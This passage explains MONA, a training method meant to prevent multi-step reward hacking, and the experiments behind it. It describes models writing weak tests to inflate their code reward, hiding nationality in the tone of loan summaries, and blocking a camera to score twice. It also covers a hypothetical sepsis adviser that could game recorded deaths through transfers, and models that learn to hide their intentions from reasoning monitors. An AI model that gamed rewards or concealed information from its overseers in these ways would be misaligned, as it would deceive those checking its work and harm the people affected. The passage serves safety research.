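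In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Suppose thorough and simple tests both earn 0.09 points, while the code earns 0.6 points with thorough tests and 1.0 with simple ones. Ordinary training adds the code's reward to the tests' reward, so simple tests get 1.09 and thorough ones get 0.69. MONA gives both sets of tests 0.09, so it doesn't favor the simple ones. In the experiment, ordinary training led to simple tests and a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

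In the second experiment, the model summarised each loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

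The penalty did not cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject, so it was more likely to find indirect ways of using it.

In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected this, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released data for a neural network agent. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

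These results are strong evidence that credit for later rewards can cause this kind of cheating. But the researchers designed the tasks to make cheating possible, and they initially told the coding model to write incorrect solutions so that training had room to improve it, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary products.

#### The cost in performance

MONA can train an agent that does better than its overseer. Suppose the approval score is the result an expert would get by taking over after the agent's action. If the expert's usual action leads to a result of 70 and another action to 75, the agent learns to take the action that leads to 75. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, such an agent does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward.

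An agent trained with MONA will usually get less measured reward than one trained on the full outcome, and it will not learn excellent strategies whose value the overseer fails to recognize. The measured reward was deliberately flawed in all three experiments, so they cannot show how much MONA would reduce performance when the reward is sound. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose mistakes people can no longer detect, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

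On the podcast AXRP (2025), Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, said that forecasts also cost money, probably more than MONA saves in computing. The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that MONA would necessarily rule out move 37, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur, which would directly test the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe.

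#### Forecasts that depend on outcomes

Letting the overseer watch what happens next, instead of forecasting it, can bring back unwanted behavior. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and using the result as the approval score. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

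MONA describes this as a danger of hindsight feedback, including RLHS, in which raters learn a simulated outcome before they judge a chat. The two sets of results are compatible. RLHS reduced false claims within a single conversation. MONA cannot do that, because it deals with actions that set up later rewards, and a false claim or flattery needs only one step.

Filan also pointed out that an overseer might wrongly approve an action because they foresee its high reward but not that the reward comes from cheating. An overseer who does not foresee the reward will not approve the action because of it, and one who sees the cheating will reject the action. Lindner thought a person was unlikely to foresee the reward but miss the cheating, but agreed that a prediction market, where people bet on results, could have this problem.

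A developer also has to choose how long each step should be. Lindner suggested the longest step in which the system could not cause catastrophic harm or set up an irreversible plan. For instance, an agent might work for an hour, rather than a day, before the overseer judges its approach.

#### Approval from a learned model

Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the camera task with models that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath also trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most settings only once.

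### Dividing the roles in a treatment adviser

Suppose a hospital trains an AI adviser for patients with sepsis and uses in-hospital deaths as the outcome measure. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 die there. The adviser could recommend moving 40 dying patients to other institutions, which would reduce recorded deaths to 120 without saving anyone. It could also recommend an unfamiliar dosing schedule that doctors distrust but that would save 20 lives.

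Training on recorded deaths rewards both, and it rewards the transfers twice as much. Training on doctors' approval probably rewards neither, but it can fail in other ways. Heath gives the example of a medical system that orders unnecessary tests, each of which seems defensible. If doctors approve every order, MONA does not stop the system from ordering too many. Hospitals can reduce these problems by giving the two signals different roles.

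#### Outcomes train the raters

The hospital could use past outcomes to correct doctors' forecasts, then train the adviser only on the corrected forecasts. If records from other hospitals showed that the unfamiliar schedule saved lives, doctors would learn to approve it. Uesato and colleagues got better reasoning from a reward model trained on answers, which is encouraging for this arrangement.

The correction can also pass on flaws in the outcome. If it uses only deaths in the hospital, it will raise the forecasts for transfers, because it misses deaths that happen elsewhere. Counting deaths within 90 days, wherever they occur, would prevent this. The hospital should learn the correction from patients whom the adviser did not treat, because otherwise the adviser could influence its own future ratings. The hospital would need to recheck the correction once the adviser begins to change treatment.

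#### Outcomes can veto a release

Alternatively, the hospital could train the adviser on doctors' approval and release it only if a randomised trial shows no increase in deaths. This resembles accelerated approval followed by a confirmatory trial, except that routine use has to wait for the result. The trial protects patients from treatments that doctors wrongly approve, but it cannot help the adviser learn the unfamiliar schedule, because it can only block the adviser's release after training.

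A useful veto needs many patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 16 to 18 percent, the trial needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.16\times0.84+0.18\times0.82)}{0.02^2}\approx 5{,}500$$

patients in each group. The developer also has to limit the number of attempts. If five equally harmful versions each have a 20 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 67 percent.

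#### Judgments set the limits

Doctors could instead decide which actions the adviser may recommend, and the hospital could train it to maximize survival within those limits. They might set a dose range for each drug and forbid transfers without a medical reason. The adviser could then learn the unfamiliar schedule if its doses were within the range. Ought describes a similar arrangement for business advice, in which people select several sensible actions and a model of long-term results chooses among them. HERO's gate reverses these roles by using the outcome check to set the limits and a learned score to rank answers within them.

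The limits work only if people can recognise violations. *Steering RL Training* tested this with coding models by penalising or discarding attempts that a monitor flagged as cheating. It reports that a perfectly accurate monitor stopped the cheating without lowering coding performance. Less accurate monitors still reduced cheating but tended to make the models worse at coding.

A strict limit on doses is harder to evade than a penalty for suspicious language because, as the loan experiment suggests, an adviser could describe some patients as hopeless to persuade doctors to transfer them. Rogero also cites evidence that penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide them and keep cheating.

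| Arrangement | Transfers that only lower recorded deaths | Unfamiliar schedule that saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| Train on recorded deaths | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Train on doctors' approval | Rejected if doctors see the problem | Probably rejected |
| Outcomes train the raters | Rewarded if the correction uses deaths in the hospital | Rewarded once other records support it |
| Outcomes can veto a release | Caught only if doctors object or the trial follows patients after transfer | Not discovered |
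| Judgments set the limits | Blocked if doctors forbid them | Found if the limits allow it |

For this adviser, the best choice is probably to combine limits with a veto. Doctors would decide which treatments the adviser may try, and the hospital would train it on 90-day survival within those limits and release it only if it passed a randomised trial with new patients. Doctors could widen the limits when a separate trial supported an unfamiliar treatment. This arrangement would delay some improvements, but a harmful treatment would reach routine care only if both the doctors and the trial missed the harm.
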